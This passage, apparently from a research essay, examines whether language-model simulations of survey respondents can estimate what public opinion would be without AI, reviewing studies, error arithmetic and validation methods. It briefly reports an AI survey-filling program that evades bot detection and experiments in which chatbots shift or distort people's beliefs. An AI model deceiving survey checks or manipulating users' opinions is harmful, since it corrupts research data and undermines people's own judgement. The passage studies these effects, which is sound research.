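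A survey simulation can do without this step, because a base model can complete survey prompts with no conversational training at all.

### Text and surveys from after 2022

Adding later text to a model whose training data ends in 2022 would expose it to AI's influence, even if the text were about unrelated subjects such as local news, rent or football. Removing every page that mentions AI would still leave pages that AI wrote and pages by people whose views AI has changed.

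AI-written text would also bias the estimate toward the opinions chatbots express, because a model trained on a web full of their output would treat those opinions as more common among people than they are. Filtering by date is the only simple way to exclude this text, and it is imperfect because companies were already selling GPT-3's services to marketers and other writers before ChatGPT came out.

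Paid online surveys have a similar problem. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published results from an AI program he built to fill in questionnaires by itself. In his abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the program's answers looked just like a person's and it evaded detection.

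This shows that AI can fake survey answers, but not how often anyone uses it to do so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger and mix up several risks. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of chatbots so far. Two of the study's authors also work for Prolific, but Natalia Pinzón, a researcher not involved in it, called it rigorous. She sees a broader problem in organised fraud by people, who sometimes use language models to write their answers.

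A small amount of contamination would change an average only slightly. If 58% of real people agree with a statement, 90% of AI-written answers do, and 5% of all answers come from AI, the survey will show 59.6% agreement. That 1.6-point error is much smaller than the typical 12-point error of Pew's simulated respondents. Contamination would matter more if the AI-written answers were concentrated in one group, such as young men, whose answers pollsters often weight heavily because young men are hard to reach.

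Surveys that recruit people by post, as Pew does, are much safer, because nobody can sign up a thousand fake participants.

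## Can simulated people show how opinion would have moved?

Even with a perfect model of the public in late 2022, researchers would still have to estimate almost four years of change to get Y0. Census figures can account for voters who have died or turned 18 since then, but not for people changing their minds. Researchers have tried to estimate those changes of mind from gaps in old surveys, a model's reactions to single events, and simulated people who talk to one another.

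### Filling the gaps in a long survey

The General Social Survey has interviewed Americans since 1972, but it has asked most of its questions in only one or two years. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model to estimate the answers to a question in years when the survey left it out. They call this retrodiction.

The data contain answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions, each reduced to two options, over 33 rounds of interviews up to 2021. The model represents each question, person and year as a list of 50 numbers. For questions, a small language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the wording into numbers, so questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists for people and years start out random, and training adjusts them until they help predict the answers.

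The model joins the three lists into one list x₀ of 150 numbers and passes it through several layers of the form

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and training sets the numbers in W and b. Because of the multiplication, the same person can lean one way on taxes and another on marriage, and a question can mean something different in 1975 and 2015. The last step gives the probability that this person would agree. Averaging these probabilities over everyone interviewed that year, with survey weights, gives an estimate for the public.

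To test this, Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the question-year pairs, such as every answer to one question in 1990, and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this until they had hidden each pair once. The estimated shares had a correlation above 0.98 with the real ones, and 74% of them were within 5 points. When they instead hid a question in every year, so that the model had only its wording to use, the correlation fell to 0.68 and only 17.5% of the estimates were within 5 points.

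The difference arises because, when only one year is missing, the model was still trained on answers to the same question in other years and on answers to other questions from the people interviewed in the missing year. Kim and Lee measured how much each list of numbers contributes by shuffling it, for example by giving people one another's numbers. They then calculated the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, where guessing would score 50%. Shuffling the people lowered this from 86% to 72%, while shuffling the years lowered it by less than a percentage point. So the model learns what changed in a given year mostly from the people interviewed that year.

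Even the result that seems most useful for the no-AI world depends on interviews from around the time being estimated. Kim and Lee report separately on cases where the model had seen the question only in years before the hidden one. The average error was 4.9 points, and accuracy declined only slightly when the gap was eight years or more. For example, the survey stopped asking in 1996 whether people favoured busing Black and white children to school in other districts, yet the model's estimate for 2019 was very close to a Gallup result that year. But the training data included what Americans interviewed in the late 2010s thought about many other things. Nobody has interviewed anyone in the no-AI world of 2026, so the model would have no people to average over, and its list of numbers for that year would stay random.

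Retrodiction could still help estimate where opinion started. Suppose pollsters first asked in 2024 whether getting help with an essay is cheating. People interviewed in 2022 had answered other questions, perhaps about schools and honesty, and the model could use those answers to estimate what they would have said about essays. Kim and Lee did something similar with same-sex marriage, using answers from 2006 onwards to estimate support back to 1972. Their estimates closely followed other organisations' polls, which began in 1992. For the essay question, though, the model would have to use answers from people who already had chatbots to learn how views on essays relate to other views. If chatbots changed that relationship, the estimate for 2022 would be wrong.

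Kim and Lee also compared their estimates with other organisations' polls in 624 cases where the General Social Survey hadn't asked the question that year. The estimates differed from the polls by 12 points on average. Where the General Social Survey had asked the question, its results differed from the other polls by 11.2 points on average, so the model was nearly as close to the other polls as a real survey. The comparison also shows how much sampling and survey design matter, since two surveys of real people that ask much the same thing can differ by more than the 8-point effect of AI in the example at the start.

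Fitting a trend to a question's earlier results and reading off the missing year is much simpler than Kim and Lee's model and did about as well. On questions with at least two earlier results, the best version had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the model across all questions. The model was better when the nearest real result was at least three years away (4.7 points against 5.4). But one can extend a trend from pre-2023 polls to 2026 without any respondents from that year, which the model can't do. A simulation adds nothing to an estimate of Y0 unless it can beat this trend on past data.

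### A public that stands still

Digital twins give some idea of what a model does when it has to estimate recent changes in opinion on its own. Pew Research Center asked real adults and their digital twins about President Trump in January and April 2026. His approval fell from 37% to 34% among the real adults but was 46% both times among the twins.

Trump's real approval was last that high in February 2025, at 47%. Most of the later decline was among Republicans and people who lean Republican, whose approval fell from 84% when his term began to 69% by April 2026. Their twins stayed at 88%. The model may have been repeating opinion from early 2025, which its training text and the twins' profiles both covered. It may also have applied a general rule that Republicans approve of a Republican president, which would give the same answer in any month. Either way, these twins would not have shown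 a researcher that approval had changed.

Giving a model access to the news may not be enough to correct its estimates. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a collection of daily answers from language models during the 2024 presidential campaign. The models, some of which could search the internet, predicted what percentage of voters would have a favourable opinion of each candidate. All nine that gave usable answers about Kamala Harris overestimated her popularity. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls. The models with internet access were not consistently more accurate, even though polls were published throughout the campaign.

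In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated people life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news ahead of the 2026 elections to the House of Representatives. The simulated people then answered in stages modelled on how psychologists think people respond to surveys. They were more favourable to the Democrats than simulated people who had only demographic details. This difference was in the direction the polls suggested but was too large, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7. Simulated people who formed their judgement from news gave the Democrats a larger lead than those who saw none, though Jonaitis and colleagues stress that this difference is uncertain.

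Polls can be wrong as well, so a comparison with election results is more informative. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* made one for 14 competitive Senate races. The company adapted its earlier national simulation to single states, with 1,000 simulated people in each, and adjusted the populations to match the 2024 vote and current national figures for party membership. It also used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol. Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election, when no model could have read the results, and compared them with the polling averages of the same day:

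| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the lead of one party over the other | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count more. Part of it comes from the lean that all the races share. Subtracting the square of that lean from the average squared miss and taking the root again leaves about 6 points for the simulated voters and 5 for the polls. The difference is small and, with only 14 races, could be due to chance. Verasight sells human panels, and it used the early vote counts. Still, an 8-point error is respectable for a forecast of this kind.

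The result is less encouraging for the no-AI world. The simulated voters came close partly because Verasight had tied them to the last election and to party membership in 2026, and a researcher estimating Y0 has no such figures for a society that didn't exist. The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose views are hardest to predict from party membership and past votes. Two simulations of the same electorate in the same autumn also missed in opposite directions. Verasight's voters were too Republican, while those of Jonaitis and colleagues were 10 points more Democratic than the polls, so nobody could have corrected one by assuming that simulated voters always lean the same way.

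Models can follow changes in opinion when they learn from what people wrote at the time. In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) collected the posts of 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020. For each week, they fine-tuned a small add-on to a base model on that week's posts, about 385,000 on average, and then asked the model questions from a weekly British survey of people's moods. For several emotions, the model's answers rose and fell with the real public's through the start of the pandemic. The method needs no survey answers for training, but it does need posts from the time, and no such posts exist for a world without AI.

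The other option is to start from old answers and let the model adjust them. *Matching-LLM* does this with a weighted average,

M = hH + (1 − h)L,

where H is the result from an earlier survey or election, L is the simulated result, and h is the weight on the past. On six survey questions that had played no part in choosing the weights, the combination was closer to the real average than the language model alone in 11 of 12 comparisons, counting the United States and China separately. But on all six Chinese questions the old survey alone was closer still.

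For the 2024 presidential election, the combination gave the Republicans 310 electoral votes, compared with 312 in reality. This total overstates its accuracy, because the combination got two states wrong, as did the past results alone. Every state has at least three electoral votes, so the total could be off by only two because the errors went in opposite directions and almost cancelled out. The weight on past results was 0.82, although the 2020 election had suggested about 0.90. Even at 0.82, the language model gets less than a fifth of the weight. For Y0, a researcher could use a survey from late 2022 as H and a simulation as L, but would have to take h from an earlier period, because choosing it requires a known result.

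### Meeting an event for the first time

Much of what happened between 2023 and 2026 would probably have happened without chatbots. A researcher could describe these events to a model whose training ended in 2022 and ask how people would react. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) ran the closest existing test of this idea in *In Silico Sociology*. They asked the original GPT-3, a base model whose training text ended in October 2019, about COVID-19.

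The researchers began each prompt by introducing the speaker as a strong conservative and lifelong Republican who had voted for Trump, or as a strong liberal and lifelong Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton. They then wrote that the COVID-19 pandemic had become one of the biggest political issues and that there was controversy over, for example, whether face masks should be mandatory. The prompt ended with words such as "I believe this is a", and GPT-3 completed the sentence. The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and collected 500 completions from each speaker for each wording, 179,000 in all. A program then scored whether each completion was closer in meaning to, say, "good idea" or "bad idea".

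In 84% of predictions, GPT-3's simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in surveys during the pandemic. The simulated liberals were more willing to wear masks and get vaccinated and more in favour of requiring both, while the conservatives preferred to leave the choice to individuals. When GPT-3 had to add a reason, the two sides differed in how much they trusted the government and scientists and in whether they put safety or freedom first.

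The result was hard to predict. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of death, threats and contamination, and that Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Someone who relied on that research could have predicted the opposite of what happened. GPT-3 made this mistake on some questions. Its simulated conservatives were more in favor than its simulated liberals of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars and restaurants, and the two groups did not differ on whether masks work.

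But guessing would get the direction right half the time, so this is a lenient test. Pew's twins would also have passed it on the American strikes against Iran in 2026. In the simulation, 93% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats approved of the strikes, compared with 67% and 9% in reality. The twins still overstated approval among the whole public by 12 points, at 48% instead of 36%. Kozlowski and colleagues simulated only two kinds of committed partisan, so their results can't provide a figure for the whole public.

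The prompts also contained some hindsight. They covered 49 disputes about a pandemic that nobody could have listed in October 2019, and the researchers told GPT-3 that each issue was already controversial. For the no-AI world, a researcher can list the disputes that have arisen since 2022 and leave out those about AI. But the list would miss disputes that would have arisen only without AI, and it would include some that AI helped to start even though nobody mentioned AI.

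The first surveys on COVID-19 found little disagreement between the parties, but a sizable gap had opened by March 2020 as politicians and commentators took sides. GPT-3 gives one answer to a described event, with no indication of whether it represents people's views after a week or after a year. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that existing beliefs guided the dispute over the virus, but they also expect the method to fail when a movement or an influential person takes public debate in a new direction. Surveys would reveal such a failure for COVID-19, but it would go unnoticed in an estimate of Y0.

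### Predicting the result of an experiment

A survey experiment shows some participants a message, such as an argument for a policy, and compares their answers with those of participants who didn't see it. AI's effect on opinion is also a difference between two conditions, a world with AI and a world without it, so a model that can predict the results of such experiments might also predict this effect directly. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4's ability to predict experimental results in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, using 476 effects from experiments with about 105,000 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated closely with the real effects, as Ku and colleagues noted. The predictions were also at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

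According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the study has since appeared in *Nature*, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as its lead author. In the published version, the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's cutoff, so GPT-4 wasn't just repeating results from its training data. The correlation was lower in a second collection of very large studies, each of which compared many messages or other interventions.

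The main weakness is that the simulated effects were systematically too large, as *Matching-LLM* also notes. Experiments with known results could show by what factor models exaggerate, and dividing by that factor would correct the estimates if it were always the same. But no experiment has measured the effect of four years of AI, so none can show whether the same factor applies to it.

More human data improves the predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). The best model's predictions for studies it had not seen were 36% closer to the real distributions of answers. However, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes from earlier evaluations that simulated participants sometimes come close to real ones but are unreliable.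 It mainly investigates ways to use a model's predictions without replacing the human participants.

People's exposure in these experiments also differs from their exposure to AI in daily life. A typical participant reads one message alone and answers a few minutes later. AI has reached people over several years, through their work, their children's homework and articles whose origin they don't know. One can't simply multiply the effect of one message by the number of messages, because people forget some of what they read, the tenth version of an argument usually persuades less than the first, and a person who changes their mind may persuade a friend.

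### Letting simulated people talk

Only an agent-based social simulation includes that last step. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. Its simulated users read and wrote posts so that the researchers could compare different news feeds. Most of these simulations repeat roughly the same cycle, which is easy to follow with a single character, such as the receptionist in Ohio.

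1. **Observe.** The program picks some messages from characters she is connected to and puts them in the prompt. Perhaps a neighbour writes that a teacher failed his son for using an essay-writing service.
2. **Remember.** A language model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so the program stores what she has read and said. It adds the most relevant parts, or a summary, to the new prompt.
3. **Speak.** The model writes a message in her voice, and the program delivers it to other characters.
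4. **Revise.** The model states her current opinion, for instance as a number from 0 to 100, and the program saves it for her next turn.

The next round begins once every character has had a turn. *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, by Gu, Luo and colleagues, also lets the model change who is connected to whom, since people tend to drift away from those they disagree with.

The older models of DeGroot and of Friedkin and Johnsen use an explicit formula for how people revise their opinions. When a language model simulates the people, that rule is hidden in the model's parameters, so it is unclear whether the characters behave as the researcher intended, as Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) warn in *Sense and Sensitivity*. For example, a character described as stubborn might write stubborn messages and still give way a little in every round.

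In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had simulated people discuss topics on which science has a clear answer, such as climate change. The groups showed a strong tendency to move towards agreement on that answer, which real societies don't reliably do. When the researchers instructed the simulated people to favour information that confirmed their existing views, opinions split into camps. That looks more realistic, but the researchers' instruction determined whether the groups agreed or divided.

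Questions about values have no correct answer for the characters to settle on, so they may move towards the model's default answer, which post-training has partly shaped. Chuang and colleagues didn't test whether this happens. If it does, a simulated society without AI would gradually adopt an AI system's opinions, which is the influence the simulation is supposed to remove.

The movement in each round can be tiny and still ruin the result. Suppose 50% of the characters agree with a statement at the start, the model's own tendency is towards 80%, and each round closes a fraction λ of the remaining distance. After t rounds the share is

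80 − 30(1 − λ)ᵗ.

With λ = 0.02, the first round moves the share from 50% to 50.6%. If a round stands for a month, the four years from late 2022 take 48 rounds, and the share reaches 68.6%. If a round stands for a week, the share ends above 79%. The programmer's choice of round length has nothing to do with public opinion, yet here it changes the result by 11 points.

Random errors would do much less damage than a constant error in one direction, because upward and downward errors would partly cancel out. If each round added a random error of typically 0.6 points, the total after 48 rounds would typically be about 4 points. A constant error is also very hard to notice early on. A survey of 1,000 real people has a typical sampling error of about 1.6 points, so comparing the first round with human answers would not reveal an error of 0.6 points.

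A researcher could limit the drift by tying each person to their original opinion, as Friedkin and Johnsen do. If the original opinion gets a tenth of the weight in every round, the share in this example settles below 55%. But the tie restrains all change, including any that would really have happened between 2022 and 2026. To set the weight correctly, the researcher would have to know how much people's views would have moved, which is what the simulation was meant to estimate.

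Running the society twice, once with chatbots and once without, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the two runs start at 58% and 50%, an effect of 8 points, and the model pulls both towards 80%. The gap shrinks by the same fraction each round, and after 48 rounds it is 3 points. AI would then appear to have had little effect on public opinion, but only because the model had pulled both simulated publics towards the same view.

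Few projects check for errors of this kind. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed social simulations built on language models in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that many researchers had relied only on their own impression of whether the characters' behaviour was believable. This check could miss the drift in the society described above, because any single round would probably seem believable.

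## How could anyone check an estimate about a world that never existed?

Researchers can use a few real people's answers to correct a simulated survey, as Gligorić's slides recommend. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give its formula for an average:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

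Here f(X) is the simulated answer of a person with characteristics X. The first term is the average simulated answer across a large number N of profiles, for instance from a census. For the second term, researchers interview n real people, simulate the same people, subtract each simulated answer from the real answer Y, and average the differences. In an invented example, 62% of 10,000 simulated people agree with a statement. Among 100 real people, 48% agree, but the simulator puts their agreement at 60%. That is 12 points too high, so the corrected share is 62% minus 12 points, or 50%.

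This works even with a badly biased simulator, because the second term estimates the bias and removes it. The result is more precise when the simulated answers predict the real ones well. If R² is the share of the variation in real answers that the predictions explain, n interviews give about as much precision as n / (1 − R²) interviews would without the predictions. With an R² of 0.1, 100 interviews are as precise as 111. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions about opinions and health from two large American surveys. Statistical models trained on human answers improved precision as much as 7% to 12% more interviews would have, and language models added less.

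### How many real people it takes

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested the correction with only 100 real people. They used four methods to simulate answers to three questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. With the best form of correction, they were off by 3% to 5%.

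Most of this improvement came from the 100 people. The best form of correction multiplies each simulated answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. A weight of 0 leaves the simulation out. The simulation counted for little, with average weights of 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. Giving it full weight (λ = 1) made the results less precise than using the 100 real answers alone. At best, the simulation improved precision as much as interviewing 14 more people. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would reduce the typical sampling error from 5 points to 4.7.

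Other results show how useful a few real answers can be. In *Synthetic social data* (2025), a sample of two people was more accurate than the language models over 60% of the time. Krsteski and colleagues divided up 1,000 human answers and got the smallest error by using 200 to fine-tune the model and 800 to correct its estimates. *Beyond the Mean* found fine-tuning better than correction on nearly every measure, but its measures included how well the simulation matched individuals and the relationships in the data, which correcting an average isn't designed to fix.

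The number of people needed also varies by question, because a simulator matches real opinion more closely on some subjects than others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses a collection of old questions, answered by both people and models, to help a researcher decide how many people to ask about each new one.

### Nobody to interview in the no-AI world

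Correcting an estimate of Y0 in this way requires Yᵢ, the real answers of some people in the no-AI world, and no such answers exist. Interviewing people today doesn't help, because the correction applies only to the population the interviewees come from. Wei and Zhu say the method doesn't justify "extrapolation to a different population".

Without interviews from the no-AI world, two researchers could use the same data and disagree about whether AI raised or lowered agreement with a statement. Suppose that 52% of real adults agree with it today, and a simulator estimates 40% for today and 44% for the no-AI world. One researcher could compare the real figure with the simulated no-AI figure and conclude that AI raised agreement by 52 − 44 = 8 points. The other could compare the two simulated figures and conclude that AI lowered it by 4 points, since 40 − 44 = −4.

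Let e₁ be the simulator's error for today and e₀ its error for the no-AI world. The simulated shares are then Y1 + e₁ and Y0 + e₀, and the two comparisons give

reality minus simulation = (Y1 − Y0) − e₀,

simulation minus simulation = (Y1 − Y0) + (e₁ − e₀).

The first comparison is right only if the simulator makes no error about the no-AI world. That is hard to believe of a simulator that is 12 points too low for today. The second is right only if the simulator makes the same error in both worlds. A poll can measure e₁, but nothing can measure e₀, and the answer depends on it:

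| Simulator's error in the no-AI world (e₀) | True share in the no-AI world (Y0) | AI's true effect (Y1 − Y0) |
|---|---|---|
| −12 points | 56% | −4 points |
| −8 points | 52% | 0 |
| 0 | 44% | +8 points |

Comparing the two simulations is usually better, because any error they share cancels out. But the comparison still includes errors they don't share, such as leakage, which pulls the simulated no-AI world towards today's opinions and has no such effect on the simulation of today.

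The two errors would have to be very similar for the comparison to be useful. Suppose each is typically 12 points, about the average error that Pew found for its simulated respondents. If the errors are unrelated, the estimated effect will typically be off by 17 points. If their correlation is 0.9, it will still typically be off by more than 5. Reducing that to 2 points would require a correlation of nearly 0.99.

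### How large is the effect they are looking for?

Errors of this size would matter less if AI had changed opinion by 30 or 40 points. The evidence so far on how much AI changes opinion comes mostly from experiments on single conversations. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans rated their agreement with policy proposals, talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. A quarter of the participants were in a control group that talked to the model about travel instead.

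After people discussed the proposals for about ten minutes, their ratings had changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the political proposals, and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. These changes, 9% and 13% of the scale, can't be compared directly with Pew's 12-point error, although they look about as large. The averages treat every change as positive, whichever way the person moved, whereas Y1 − Y0 is a net figure. Some people would also have given a slightly different rating the second time without any conversation. AI's net effect on the public could therefore be much smaller.

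Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes in opinion with those in earlier "deliberative polls", in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the same proposals. Across the 65 proposals, talking to a model tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as deliberation had. The control group showed no such pattern. The six models also had very similar effects, so the opinions of people who use different chatbots may be moving in the same direction.

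AI has larger effects when it tries to persuade. Hewitt and colleagues call their effects modest compared with those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where the models had instructions to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than human experts. The size of the effect also depends on what people think of the AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning before the conversation cut the effect by about 46%, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that AI persuades people less when they believe it is politically biased. Studies of participants who had heard few such warnings may therefore overestimate AI's effect on a public that has heard many.

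AI can also influence people who only want information. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written summaries of history subtly shifted readers' opinions, even when they were accurate and answered neutral questions.

Some of AI's effects may not show up in the share of people who agree. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that GPT-4 could make people less certain of their views but not more certain. Someone who becomes less sure but still agrees counts the same in Y1 and Y0. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum and report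 that liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative after ChatGPT's release. They attribute this to comments people wrote with ChatGPT, which tended to echo the post they were replying to. The study measured what appeared on the forum, and the users' own opinions may have changed less.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see how often they might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The study measured the potential for harm, not actual changes of opinion, so ordinary influence of the sort in *DeliberationBench* could be much more common.

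None of this research measures the effect of four years of AI on a whole public. On most political questions, a net effect above 10 points would be surprising, since few everyday conversations are about politics and some of the changes cancel out. A simulator with a typical error of 12 points is therefore too inaccurate to show even which way AI moved opinion on most questions. The effect could be larger for questions about AI itself, or about schoolwork and writing, where AI has changed what people do.

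### Testing the method on the past

The usual ways of validating a simulation, such as those listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), compare it with human data. No such data exist for a world without AI, so researchers can only test parts of the method on cases where they do. Whether this avoids the circularity of using AI to estimate opinion without AI is a separate question.

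The most useful of these cases is the autumn of 2022, because pollsters interviewed the public just before ChatGPT came out. A researcher could take a model with a training cutoff in late 2018, use it to simulate public opinion four years later, and compare the result with real polls from late 2022. This would show how large the errors become over a period as long as the one from 2022 to 2026, and whether the simulation predicts opinion better than extending the trend in earlier polls. The findings would apply to 2022 to 2026 only if opinion is about as predictable in both periods. The pandemic began in 2020, so the test may be unusually hard.

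This test wouldn't show whether a researcher can remove AI's influence from a current model's answers, because it involves no AI to remove. To test that, the researcher could ask a 2026 model to answer as people did in autumn 2022 and compare its answers with the same polls. If the simulated answers were closer to 2026 opinion than the real 2022 answers were, leakage would be a likely cause. But this second test doesn't require the model to carry opinion forward in time. Estimating Y0 requires removing AI and carrying opinion forward at once, and the two steps may interfere with each other. For example, a model might suppress its knowledge of AI well when describing 2022, which its training data covers in detail, but fail when it has to invent a 2026 without AI.

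The researcher could also use the simulator's 2022 error as a correction. In the invented example, suppose the simulator puts agreement at 45% for autumn 2022, when a real poll found 50%. Adding the missing 5 points to its estimate of 44% for the no-AI world gives 49%, so the estimated effect of AI becomes 52 − 49 = 3 points. This is a third answer from the same simulator, after +8 and −4. It is right if the simulator's error would have stayed the same for four years in a world without AI, which nobody can observe either.

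Old polls have another weakness as a test, which is that their results are public. A researcher may adjust the prompts until the simulation matches the results, and the model may have seen them during training. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows how to avoid both problems. It built simulated respondents from people's answers to a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, had them answer new questions for the 2026 survey, and publicly registered the predictions before any human had answered. A researcher could register predictions about 2027 in the same way. That would fairly test whether the method can project opinion into the future, but only in a world with AI.

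Researchers could test whether the simulator estimates effects correctly by applying it to an earlier change in technology. Television, for instance, reached some towns years before others. A researcher could simulate the same town with and without television and check whether the difference in opinion matches the real difference between early and late towns. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment from the 2024 US elections in which creators who post mostly about politics led people to follow politics more closely. A simulator that predicted five times the real effect would probably also exaggerate AI's effect.

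This check assumes that AI influences people much as the earlier medium did, which is doubtful. Unlike a television programme, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot's replies depend on what each user writes. The model's training data may also describe the earlier effect, in which case the model could simply repeat the published finding. And researchers know only some of television's effects, because they can compare towns that got it early with towns that got it late, but they can't poll a version of the country in which it never spread, just as they can't poll the no-AI world.

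### People who use little AI, and people who give it up

People who use little or no AI are poor stand-ins for the public of a world without AI, but they are more useful if a survey interviewed the same people before late 2022 and again now. In a hypothetical example, agreement rises from 50% to 58% among people who came to use AI a lot, and from 46% to 50% among people who didn't. The extra 4-point rise among heavy users is an estimate of AI's effect on them. If a simulator shows an effect in the opposite direction, the researcher has reason to distrust either the simulator or the survey estimate. The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, and it misses any effect AI had on both groups.

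A randomised trial avoids the problem that AI users and non-users are different kinds of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. It randomly assigned them to give up AI for either 14 days or one, using a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

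The trial measured loneliness, mood, well-being, social life and work, but not political or moral opinions, which a future trial could include. Researchers could simulate the participants with and without AI, register the predicted difference, and compare it with the real one. Of these checks, only this one lets researchers control whether people use AI. But it would need far more people. With 625 participants split into two groups, the difference between two shares near 50% has a typical sampling error of 4 points. An effect of 8 points would be barely detectable, and an effect of 2 points would be undetectable unless the researchers reduced the error by also using people's answers from before the trial.

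More seriously, giving up AI for two weeks doesn't undo its earlier effects. Someone a chatbot persuaded in 2024 won't change back just because an extension blocks the chatbot in 2026. AI also still reaches participants through other people. A trial that finds no change in opinion would therefore be weak evidence that AI had no effect. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the effects don't depend only on current use. Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts longer, and the 14-day group was still less lonely two weeks after the trial ended. A fifth of the participants also dropped out, and people who accept $40 a week to stop using AI may depend on it less than others do.

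Researchers can also do the reverse and assign people to use AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which shifted their preferences even when they hadn't chosen AI support. A trial like this would ideally start with people who have never used AI. Zhao and colleagues point out that such people are becoming scarce, so they expect trials in which existing users stop using AI to become more necessary.

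### Checks that need few or no human answers

If simulators built by different teams give different estimates of Y0, at least one of them must be wrong. But they could all make the same mistake, so their agreement is informative only if they would have made different ones. Suppose 37 simulators each have a typical error of 12 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of all 37 will typically be off by only 2 points. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by almost 9 points, and adding more simulators will hardly help.

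Language models seem to share many of their errors. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined 37 models as survey respondents and found that they resemble one another, give too narrow a range of answers and are too consistent. According to the paper, these failures "compound rather than cancel". Even the best model scored no higher than a simple statistical model fitted to other people's answers. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and all the recent ones learned from text written after ChatGPT's release. Agreement between a prompted 2026 model, a time-bounded model and a trend fitted to old polls would be better evidence, because these methods have less in common.

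A researcher can also test whether a simulator's answers contradict each other. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as the average person. If men rate a claim 2 and women rate it 4, the average person's rating has to lie between 2 and 4. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this requirement on at least 80% of the claims, and only two did so on 90%. Only 19 combinations passed a stricter test, in which one fixed mixture of men and women had to explain the averages for every claim on a topic.

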